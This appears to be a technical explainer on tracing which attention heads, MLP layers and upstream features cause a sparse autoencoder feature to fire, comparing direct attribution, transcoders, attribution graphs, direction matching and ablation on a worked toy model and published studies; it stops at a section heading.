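# Finding the model components that cause a sparse autoencoder feature, and how the intervention method changes the answer

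## Features, model components and the question of what causes a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the vectors that the model computes as it processes text. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Chinese or a plural subject whose verb has not yet appeared. A feature fires, or is active, when it is present in a vector, and its activation is a number that measures how strongly it is present.

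Researchers who find an interesting feature want to know what made it activate. The feature they are studying is called the target feature, and its possible causes are the parts of the model that run before it. Researchers can test one of these parts by altering it and seeing how the target changes. There are many ways to do this, and they can lead to different answers about the cause, even in the same model on the same text.

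### The residual stream and what adds to it

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The rest of the model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Every layer adds its output to a running sum, one sum per token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream:

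x = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention layers + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and writes to it by adding a vector. The stream itself does no other computation. An added vector stays in the sum until the end unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding back the negative of what they read.

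Because x is a sum, we can split it into the parts that each component contributed, which helps when looking for causes. A component here is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a whole attention or MLP layer (a module) or something smaller.

The smaller thing is usually an attention head. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. For token i, a head gives every token j up to and including i a weight aᵢⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and then writes

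head output at token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where W is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. The weights aᵢⱼ come from comparing a "query" vector, computed from token i, with a "key" vector computed from each token j. So a head does two separable things. The weights settle which tokens it takes information from, and W settles what it takes and how it writes it down. An earlier component can influence a head through either. Software normally stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes the layer look like a single unit, but the arithmetic comes out the same if each head writes on its own. That is why one may treat a single head as a component.

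An MLP layer works on one token at a time, while attention combines several, a division that *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) takes as its starting point. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This non-linearity makes it hard to divide credit for an output among the inputs. Take a unit that computes ReLU(s + t − 1.5). If one of s and t is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 0, but if both are 1, the output is 0.5. Arithmetic alone does not determine how much of the 0.5 to credit to s, so one has to choose a convention.

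There is also a normalization step between the stream and each layer's weights. One common kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. One can fold the constants into the weights that come next, but not the divisor, because it depends on the whole vector. If one component writes a very long vector in some unrelated direction, every other component's contribution shrinks by the time it reaches the next layer. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis as a complication that amounts to a variable scaling. That is reasonable when analyzing weights, but removing a component from a running model also changes the scaling.

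### How a sparse autoencoder defines a feature

Why not use the model's own neurons as the units? Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The explanation they favour is superposition. On this hypothesis a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons, which works so long as only a few of the things are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. For an activation vector x it computes, for each feature i,

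pᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ  (encoder)

fᵢ = S(pᵢ)  (selection rule)

and then, from all the features together,

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …  (decoder)

The encoder gives each feature a score pᵢ, its pre-activation, by multiplying x with a learned vector eᵢ and adding a learned constant. The selection rule S turns the scores into activations and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction dᵢ, then adds up the results and a constant vector c. Training adjusts the vectors and constants so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while few features are active. For example, the SAEs that the Qwen team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026) include a set for an 8-billion-parameter model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. Each layer has its own SAE with about 64,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at each token.

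Three selection rules are common. The last column of the table shows each one applied to four features with pre-activations 5, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.

| Rule | Activation fᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | pᵢ if it is above zero, otherwise 0 | 5, 0.8, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU | pᵢ if it is above the feature's own threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | 5, 0.8, 0, 0 (every θᵢ = 0.5) |
| TopK | pᵢ if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 (k = 1) |

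Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, with a training penalty on the total size of the activations to keep them sparse. The penalty also pushes all activations towards zero, including those that should be large. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a feature's score is often slightly above zero even when the feature is absent. With ReLU, one can either accept these false positives or lower the constant bᵢ until they vanish, which makes every genuine activation too small as well. JumpReLU avoids this choice because its threshold determines whether a feature is active without reducing the scores of active features.

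TopK fixes the number of active features directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to language models as large as GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, that select 16 of 32,768 features at each token, so the sixteenth-largest score acts as a cutoff. A component can therefore switch a feature off without changing its score, by raising another feature's score above it. This cannot happen under ReLU or JumpReLU. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens during training, then replaces this competition with a fixed threshold, so in use it behaves like JumpReLU.

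The SAE's location and the preprocessing of x also matter. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: on the outputs of the attention heads, on the output of the MLP, and on the residual stream after the MLP. A residual-stream feature can depend on everything written to the stream up to that point, whereas the encoder of an attention-output SAE receives only the output of that layer's heads, so earlier components affect it through those heads. McDougall and colleagues scale all vectors by one fixed number, while Gao and colleagues scale each vector to length 1 before encoding it. Scaling to length 1 reintroduces the normalization problem inside the SAE, because a component can lower a feature's score just by making x longer in some other direction.

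No SAE reproduces its input perfectly. The part that it misses is the reconstruction error ε, so that the full account of an activation, in the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, reads

x = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + ε

In the Pythia-70M SAEs that Li used for most comparisons, ε accounts for 12.5% of the variance of the activations at one layer and 14.8% at the next. Variance is a poor guide to how much the model depends on what the SAE misses. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the two models they studied. They treat ε as a possible cause in its own right. This seems right, even though nobody can say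 what an error vector represents, because a list of upstream features (features of an SAE placed earlier in the model) that omits ε may be missing the real cause.

The word "feature" covers two vectors, which are easy to confuse and need not point the same way. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, insist on treating a feature as a pair, with an encoder vector eᵢ that reads from the residual stream and a decoder direction dᵢ that writes to it. The encoder vector matters when asking what raised a target feature's score, and the decoder direction matters when asking how an upstream feature affects later layers.

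The SAE is not part of the language model, which runs the same without it. Asking what caused a feature therefore means asking what produced a model activation to which this particular encoder assigns a high value. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Researchers can look for causes on either view, though on the second they might have asked a different question if they had used a different SAE.

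### Why the texts that activate a feature are not enough

The usual way to find out what a feature means is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. At scale, researchers have another language model write a short label based on these texts. The labels are useful, but they tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work at OpenAI that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high score, because the score depended much more on catching the cases where the feature fires than on avoiding false alarms.

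Even a better label would not show which model components cause a feature, because labels are based on the texts where the feature fires. Liu and Deng call this kind of evidence "correlational rather than mechanistic". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature with a very accurate label. It fires on the second occurrence of a word that was followed by "board" the first time, such as "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. In a million tokens, the team found only 68 places that fitted this description where the feature did not fire, and in those places "board" was clearly not the expected next word. We can infer that some attention head brought information forward from the earlier "blackboard", since the second "black" does not contain it on its own. But the texts don't show which head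 did this or which outputs of earlier layers it depended on.

The same gap appears in practical work. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the features by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. They present this as an explanation of the failure. The intervention is good evidence of what the feature does to the output, but it doesn't explain why a feature for Chinese became active during an English conversation, which one would want to know to prevent similar failures.

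Marks and colleagues gave a fuller answer by tracing how two models pick the verb in sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have". In their graph, some features detect that the main subject is plural, others mark the end of the clause in between, and later ones make the plural verb more likely. Researchers have since drawn similar graphs for individual prompts, notably the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing*, which use transcoders (sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers) in place of SAEs. One reason to include features in these graphs, and not only heads and layers, is that a head is often a vague answer because it has several unrelated roles. Kissane and colleagues estimate that this is true of at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

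Labels can also mislead about causes. Liu and Deng found features that strongly affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Such a feature might well be a cause of a target feature with an unrelated label, and someone searching the labels for likely causes would miss it.

### A small model

The methods for finding causes are easier to compare on an example that can be worked out by hand. The example model has one attention head, A, and one MLP, M, with no normalization and no reconstruction error. On the prompt of interest, A writes two features into the residual stream, with activations u and w. M reads both and writes a third quantity, m. The target feature z belongs to a ReLU SAE placed after M. The SAE's encoder weights for z are 0.5 on u, 1 on m and 0 on w.

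u = 2, w = 3  (written by A)

m = 2·ReLU(u + w − 3) = 2·ReLU(2) = 4  (written by M)

z = ReLU(0.5u + m) = ReLU(1 + 4) = 5  (the target feature)

Some methods also depend on what the model does on other texts. In this dataset, w is always 3, while u is 1 on half of the texts and 2 on the other half. The prompt of interest is one of the texts with u = 2.

This small model has the properties that make it hard to identify causes in real models: A can affect the target both directly and through M, M has a threshold, and one of the quantities M relies on never varies in the data. Reasonable methods will therefore disagree about whether A or M is responsible for z.

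## Adding up what each component writes directly into a feature

It is possible to divide a target feature's score among components without altering the model at all. An SAE on the residual stream computes the feature's pre-activation as p = e · x + b, and x is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

p = b + e · embedding + e · o₁ + e · o₂ + e · o₃ + …

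where o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the earlier components. Each term e · o is that component's direct contribution, the part of the score that its output supplies without passing through a later component.

In the small model, where A writes u and w and M writes m, the contributions to z are:

direct contribution of A = 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 1

direct contribution of M = 1 × 4 = 4

The two contributions add up to the full score of 5, so M looks 80% responsible. This correctly describes which vectors the encoder read. But M computed its 4 from u and w, which A wrote, and the sum leaves out this indirect contribution from A.

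If normalization first divides x by its size r, each contribution becomes e · o / r, and the contributions still add up correctly as long as r is fixed at its value from the unmodified run. Fixing r is harmless for dividing up a score the model has already computed, but it makes the contributions less reliable as predictions of what would happen if a component were removed.

Percentages like the 80% also need careful interpretation because contributions can be negative. If a third component wrote −3 along m, the score would fall to 2 and M's share would rise to 200%. If a later component erases what an earlier one wrote, both have large contributions but together add nothing to the feature. The constant b doesn't belong to any component.

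Finally, the sum describes the pre-activation, before the threshold is applied. If z had a JumpReLU threshold of 4.5, neither A's 1 nor M's 4 would be enough to activate it alone, so calling M 80% responsible for the feature being active would make little sense. An advantage of using the pre-activation is that it exists even when the feature is off, so one can see which components lowered it.

### Heads and source tokens

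Kissane and colleagues call this method direct feature attribution and apply it to attention layers. Their SAEs read the outputs of all the heads in a layer, laid end to end, before the layer's output matrix combines them. The encoder vector therefore falls into slices, one for each head:

p = b + e₁ · h₁ + e₂ · h₂ + e₃ · h₃ + …

Here h₁ is the vector from the first head and e₁ is the slice of the encoder applied to it. This SAE takes only the head outputs as input, so the split by head is exact and requires no freezing.

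One can then split each head's share by source token, since a head's vector is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. If vⱼ is the vector the first head takes from token j (its value vector), then token j contributes aᵢⱼ (e₁ · vⱼ) through that head to the score at token i. This treats the attention weights aᵢⱼ as given.

The method can show which head carried information from the earlier "blackboard" to the "board" feature described in the previous section. Kissane and colleagues computed the contributions over 10 million tokens in the small two-layer model where they had found the feature. Head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero) explained 94% of the variance. It is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. When they split the contributions by source token, "board" tokens explained most of the variance,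 and more than 99.9% of it where the feature's activation was above 5. Weak activations had more mixed sources.

A component can supply part of a feature's score without explaining any of its variance. For example, a head that added exactly 2 to the score at every token would contribute to every activation but explain none of the variance. Variance is probably the better measure for understanding why a feature fires in one place and not another, but it describes a dataset and can hide an unusual cause on a particular prompt.

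Another feature in the same model, which fires inside questions that begin with "Which", is harder to attribute to a single head, because three heads each explain more than 10% of its variance. The source tokens give a clearer result. "Which" tokens explain over half of the variance, and over 95% for activations above 2, so several heads seem to carry forward information from the same word.

Even for "board", the result is only the last step of an explanation. It does not explain why head 1.6 attended to the right token or identify which components wrote the information that the head read there.

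### Going further back, as far as the MLPs

Kissane and colleagues trace that information by repeating the sum recursively. They start with one attention feature and find the source tokens that contributed most to it. At one of those tokens, they break the residual stream into the features of a residual-stream SAE plus the reconstruction error. They then split the score of one of those features among the components that wrote to the stream. Where those components are attention layers, they break the outputs into attention features and repeat the process from one of them. They keep attention weights and normalization frozen throughout.

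They ran this on GPT-2 Small with the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", starting from the top attention feature in layer 10 at the final token. The word "is" contributed 0.52 to this feature, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11, while the start-of-text marker contributed −0.27. At "is", they picked a residual-stream feature that contributed 0.06 and split its score by component. The MLP in layer 5 supplied 3.14, and attention layers 2 and 3 supplied 2.61 and 2.21. The output of attention layer 2 contained a feature that fires on tokens following "Dave". They conclude that the model moves information about Dave through "is" to the end of the sentence.

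This seems plausible, but the trace gives it little support. The largest single contribution from "is" was the reconstruction error, at 0.13, and the traced feature supplied less than an eighth of what came from that word. The largest contributor to that feature was an MLP, and the method cannot trace back through it because the MLP is non-linear.

### Carrying the sum across an MLP

A gradient measures how much a later feature changes for a tiny change in an earlier one, so it can be used to trace effects through an MLP, but its value depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that affects some feature after the MLP. A test on one input can't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without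 it.

They replace the MLP with a transcoder. It is built like an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. An earlier feature s writes along its decoder direction dₛ and a later feature t reads with its encoder vector eₜ, so the contribution of s to the pre-activation of t at the same token is

fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation fₛ changes with the text, while the product dₛ · eₜ is fixed after training. If an attention head carries the feature from token j to token i, the contribution becomes fₛ × aᵢⱼ × (eₜ · W dₛ), where W is the head's matrix. The target can also be an SAE feature, because the formula only needs an encoder vector that reads the residual stream.

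In the small model, a transcoder could replace M with a single feature t. The encoder adds u and w and subtracts 3, so t's activation is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. The decoder writes 2 units of m for each unit of that activation. The contributions are now as follows.

| Source | Into t | Into z |
|---|---|---|
| u (written by A) | 2 | 1 |
| w (written by A) | 3 | 0 |
| t (replaces M) | none | 4 |
| constant | −3 | 0 |
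| Total pre-activation | 2 | 5 |

The column for z shows the same split as before, but the column for t now shows that A feeds M. The non-linearity is still present at t's own threshold, and the method avoids it by taking t's activation as given and starting a new sum at t.

The table also shows that the largest contribution to such a sum may not explain why one text differs from others. Here w contributes the most to t, but it has the same value on every text in the dataset, and the constant −3 cancels it exactly. All the variation in t comes from u, even though u ranks below w by size.

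A transcoder also only imitates an MLP, so it could predict the MLP's output well while combining the inputs differently. The sums would then describe the transcoder's computation, not the MLP's. Transcoder features do at least seem about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

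### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, turns these sums into a graph for a single prompt. It first replaces every MLP with transcoder features and adds back their reconstruction error as a fixed vector for each layer and token. It then freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt. The result, called a local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and its only remaining non-linearities are the features' thresholds.

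The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors, and the scores of possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = fₛ × (dₛ · g)

where g is the gradient of t's pre-activation with respect to the residual stream at the place where s writes. The gradient starts out as t's encoder vector. As one follows it back through the model, it passes unchanged along the residual stream and picks up a head's matrix and attention weight wherever a head moved information between tokens.

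The software must exclude some routes from this gradient, so it uses stop-gradients to treat the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the MLP outputs as constants. Without the stop at the MLPs, the edge from s to t would include effects that pass through other features, which already have separate edges in the graph. The stops make everything between s and t linear, so the gradient gives the contribution exactly. A feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, apart from constants.

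Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the computation in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. For each target, they place its encoder vector at the point where the target reads, run one backward pass through the model, and take dot products with what every earlier node wrote. They limit the graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing it takes only a minute or two even for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. One of their prompts ends "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continues with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" feed features that promote the word "an", so the model had apparently selected the noun before the article. This would be hard to guess from the texts that activate an "an" feature.

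In these graphs, what a head carries is part of an edge, not a separate node, and one edge may combine routes through several heads. To find which head caused a feature, a researcher would have to split the edge back into those routes. The graph also doesn't show why the heads attended where they did.

The error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph describes how an error arose. If much of a feature's score comes from errors, the trace simply ends there. *Circuit Tracing* measures how often this happens by following influence along whole paths. It takes the absolute size of each edge, scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, multiplies along every path and adds up the paths. Leaving the constant aside, this gives the following for the small model:

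influence of u on z = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

influence of w on z = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

A wrote both, so by this measure A has all of the influence on z, compared with the 20% it supplied directly. The figure is 100% because the scaling makes the influence of all starting points add up to 1, and A is the only starting point here. In a real graph, the starting points are embeddings and errors. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from embeddings when the graph used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to all later MLP outputs. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%. In both cases, the rest came from errors.

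The choice of transcoder also changes which upstream features the graph contains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next, while cross-layer transcoders merged them all into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but *Circuit Tracing* notes that it leaves out an interaction shown in the longer one, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other. If the original model does work this way, the merged features misrepresent its mechanism.

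### How much of a score the features account for

Because the direct contributions to a feature must add up to its total, we can calculate how much is missing. The best figures on this come from *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which presents attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model keeps one residual stream for the words of the prompt and another for patches of the image, and the two exchange information through attention.

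For 86 target features, the table gives the average percentage of the pre-activation that came from each source, after subtracting the constants that do not depend on the input.

| Source of the pre-activation | All 86 targets | 35 text targets | 51 image targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 61.6 | 84.1 | 46.1 |
| Errors | 19.3 | 3.5 | 30.1 |
| Input embeddings | 9.5 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Contributions too small to record | 4.7 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
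| Removed when simplifying the graph | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

The graph therefore gives a fairly full account of where a text feature's score came from, but less than half of an image feature's score comes from anything with an interpretation. This is partly because the transcoders imitate the image MLPs less accurately, missing between 4% and 30% of the variance, compared with at most about 1% for text.

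"Errors" covers two things here. One is the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, which better transcoders would reduce. The other is the contribution of features that the search found but did not trace further, because Mazur and colleagues stopped after 1,000 backward passes per graph, or about 40 minutes of computing. More computing would reduce this second part. The shares are also signed, so two large errors with opposite signs would nearly cancel. I therefore read 3.5% as the net effect of the errors on text features, which could be smaller than their actual role.

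The signs of the contributions can show that some features oppose others. When asked for "a white stop sign", the model tends to generate a red one. In the graph for an image feature that fires on red areas, features on the words "stop sign" contribute positively and features for "white" contribute negatively, but the positive contributions are larger. Texts or images that activate the red feature would not reveal this opposition, because the features for "white" reduce its activation.

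Mazur and colleagues used the graph to choose which features to suppress on eight prompts that requested an unusual color. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested color in 56.2% of images, and also suppressing three contributors from its graph raised this to 82.1%. Using three features that merely tended to be active together with the red one instead of those contributors gave 76.7%. The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% was not statistically significant, so the color results are not strong support for the graph. However, suppressing the graph's contributors spoiled the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7% for the other three features.

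### Comparing directions

Some methods compare only the directions of vectors instead of adding up contributions. They take less compute, and some need no text, but they give weaker evidence about cause.

In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) look for the attention heads associated with a concept. When the concept is an SAE feature, they collect about 100 prompts that activate it strongly, compute the cosine similarity between each head's output and the feature's decoder direction, and average it over the prompts. They keep the heads with the highest scores. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. For a "French" feature in a Gemma 2 model with 208 heads, five heads stood out, all in the later layers.

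This score differs from a direct contribution in three ways that matter for finding causes. It ignores length, so a head that writes a tiny vector exactly along the decoder direction scores higher than one that writes a large vector at an angle to it. Suppose for simplicity that, in the small model, z's decoder direction is the same as its encoder vector and u, w and m are perpendicular. M's cosine similarity is then 0.89. If M wrote 0.04 instead of 4, its contribution would be a hundred times smaller, but its similarity would still be 0.89. The score also uses the decoder direction, whereas the encoder vector determines whether the feature fires. Finally, the ranking covers heads in every layer, including any that run after the SAE's position and so cannot cause the feature to fire.

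Su and colleagues' causal evidence comes from a separate experiment. They multiplied the outputs of the five "French" heads by −1 and gave the model 3,188 questions in French. The share of answers in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%, so the heads matter a great deal for answering in French. But the experiment didn't measure the SAE feature's activation, so it doesn't show that the heads make the feature fire. Doing the same to the heads for a "San Francisco" feature led the model to list New York City and London among five cities in California, so those heads evidently carry more than the name of one city.

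Kissane and colleagues use a version that needs only the SAE's weights. Their SAEs cover all the heads of a layer side by side, so each feature's decoder direction also splits into one slice per head. They measure how strongly a head writes the feature by the length of its slice as a share of the total. They had already established that head 1.6 was an induction head, and they selected the 586 features for which its share was at least 60%. Of these, 450 behaved like induction features on real text, compared with 3 out of 500 features for which its share was below 10%. That is a good result for a method that uses no activations, although it helped that they already knew what the head did.

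Weights can mislead when there is no such knowledge to check them against. *Circuit Tracing* examined the products of decoder and encoder vectors for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. Because so many features share one residual stream, two of them can have a large product by chance even if they are never active on the same text. Such a connection contributes nothing on a real prompt, because the activation that multiplies the product is zero. Weighting the products by how often the features are active together made the list much more sensible, but it also moved some pairs with extremely small products to the top, so the ranking then depended heavily on co-occurrence.

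In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) take the decoder direction of a residual-stream feature and look for the most similar decoder direction in each of three other SAEs: one on the residual stream a layer earlier, one on the attention output and one on the MLP output. If only the earlier residual stream has a close match, the feature probably existed already and passed through the layer. If only the attention or MLP output has one, that module probably created the feature. Close matches in both the earlier residual stream and a module suggest that the module processed an existing feature. For some features, none of the three has a close match, and the method doesn't explain where the feature came from.

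In Gemma 2 2B, features with a close match in the MLP and none in the earlier stream tended to be active together with their MLP match. In the first five or so layers, many active features had no active match anywhere, and Laptev and colleagues labeled them "From nowhere". These features still have causes. An MLP can produce a new direction by combining inputs that don't resemble it, and several weak contributions can add up to a feature that none of them resembles. In the small model, a feature for m would match z well and point to M, but comparing directions would not show that M depends on w, because z's encoder gives w no weight.

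Laptev and colleagues therefore tested their matches by deleting them from the model's activations. Deleting the best match switched off the target feature considerably more often than deleting one picked at random from the five best. So similarity is some guide to cause, but the advantage came mainly from cases where a match in the earlier residual stream was active together with one in a module. For matches in the MLP or the attention layer alone, deleting the best match worked about as well as deleting a random one of the five.

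## Removing one feature compared with intervening on a whole attention or MLP layer

Laptev and colleagues intervened on the model when they deleted a matching feature to see whether the target feature switched off. An intervention shows what the target does when a possible cause is missing, which adding up contributions or comparing directions cannot show. A researcher can remove a possible cause by subtracting one feature, discarding a layer's whole output, or changing a layer's input, and each method removes something different from the model.

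### Subtracting a feature

Take an SAE on the residual stream, placed earlier than the target, and suppose that its feature i might be a cause. The activation there is x = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + ε, as before. Feature ablation replaces it with

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

and runs the rest of the model on x′. The other features, the constant c and the reconstruction error ε all stay as they were. Laptev and colleagues use a more general form, x′ = x + (r − 1)fᵢdᵢ, in which r = 0 removes the feature, r = 0.5 halves it and r = 2 doubles it.

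*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) computes the same x′ in more steps. It encodes the activation, sets the chosen features to zero, decodes, and adds the original error back. For one feature, this gives x̂ − fᵢdᵢ + ε, which equals x − fᵢdᵢ.

The experimenter also has to choose which tokens to intervene on. Laptev and colleagues changed only the token where the target feature fired, whereas *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, subtracts the feature from every token. Attention moves information between tokens, so if a head reads the feature from an earlier token, subtracting it only at the later token doesn't stop the head from reading it.

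Subtracting feature i's vector does not necessarily bring the feature's score to zero. If the SAE encoded x′, the score would be pᵢ − fᵢ(eᵢ · dᵢ). Any other feature whose encoder vector has a nonzero dot product with dᵢ would also change slightly.

### Keeping or losing the reconstruction error

A shortcut is to stop after decoding and put the edited reconstruction into the model:

x′ = x̂ − fᵢdᵢ = x − fᵢdᵢ − ε

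This removes the error along with the feature, and the effect can be large. Suppose the small model from the first section has an SAE between A and M with a feature for u but none for w, so w makes up the error. Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction without removing any feature already gives m = 2·ReLU(2 + 0 − 3) = 0 and z = 1. If we compare later runs with the original z = 5, every feature we remove will seem to cause at least 80% of z, even features that have no effect on it.

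One remedy is to compare the run without the feature to a run with the complete reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, do this when they measure how much worse a model predicts text without a given feature. They report the damage from the reconstruction separately, as the "splice cost". This makes the comparison fair, but it describes a model that already lacks the reconstruction error. In the example, removing u lowers z from 1 to 0 in that model, but from 5 to 0 in the intact model. Adding the error back is better for finding causes.

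*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the reconstruction error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so neither part can be treated as negligible noise.

### Intervening on a module

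A module takes the stream x as input and adds its output o, so the stream becomes x + o. A module intervention replaces o with another value o′. The simplest choice is o′ = 0, called zero ablation, but o′ can also be the module's average output. The same operation works for a single attention head.

An SAE trained on the module's output o would split it into a constant, a sum of features and an error. Zero ablation removes all three at once and can also change the normalization.

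A module intervention is broader than a feature ablation in this respect, but zero-ablating one module removes only that module's contribution along a feature's direction. Ablating the feature in the residual stream removes everything the embedding and all earlier modules wrote along that direction.

One can also subtract the feature from a module's input while leaving it in the residual stream. The stream after the module is then x + M(x − fᵢdᵢ), where M(·) is the module's computation. Only this module receives the edited input, so the intervention tests whether the feature acts through it.

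The table compares the options for a module M that reads x. In the third row, j is a feature of an SAE on M's output.

| Operation | Stream after M | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate residual-stream feature i before M | x′ + M(x′), with x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ | What all earlier components wrote along i, and what M computed from it |
| Subtract i from M's input only | x + M(x − fᵢdᵢ) | What M computed from i |
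| Ablate feature j of M's output | x + M(x) − fⱼdⱼ | One feature of M's output |
| Zero-ablate M | x | M's features, constant and error |

### The operations in the small model

In the small model, A writes u = 2 and w = 3, M writes m = 2·ReLU(u + w − 3), and the target is z = ReLU(0.5u + m). The next table shows zero ablation with everything later recomputed, meaning that M runs again on its changed input. (Holding M frozen at its old output would give different numbers.)

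| Removed | u | w | m | z | Fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Feature u | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Feature w | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| All of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All of M | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| u, from M's input only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 80% |

The falls for u and w add up to 180%, and so do those for A and M. M writes something only when u and w together exceed 3, so removing either one also removes all of m, and the table counts that loss under both. Ablation measures how much of z would be lost without a component, not the component's share of z, so the percentages need not add up to 100% and shouldn't be shown in a pie chart.

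The effect of a joint ablation therefore cannot be predicted by adding the effects of separate ones. Removing u lowers z by 5 and removing w lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 5, not 9. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring this in real models by removing different subsets of a group of features on each prompt, keeping the rest of the activation fixed, and checking whether the effects of removing single features predict the effects of removing the subsets.

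In the previous section, A's direct contribution was 20% of z, and w's was zero. Measured by ablation, A accounts for 100% of z and w for 80%, because ablation also includes their effects through M. M accounts for 80% under both methods, since there is no later component between M and z.

If the embedding instead supplies half of u, A writes only 1 of the 2 units. Ablating the feature u still removes both units and brings z to 0, but zero-ablating A leaves the embedding's unit in place, so z falls only to 0.5. The claim that u caused z is therefore different from the claim that A caused z.

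The effects of partial removal also need careful interpretation. If we halve w in the original example, m falls to 1 and z to 2, a drop of 60%. With a third of w left, z is 1, and removing the rest doesn't change it. Laptev and colleagues found that target features in Gemma 2 2B also respond nonlinearly to scaling down their predecessors, and they took this as a sign that other routes still carry the information. That may be right, but a threshold in an MLP or in the target's own SAE would produce a similar curve without any other route.

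### Removing the target feature shows its consequences

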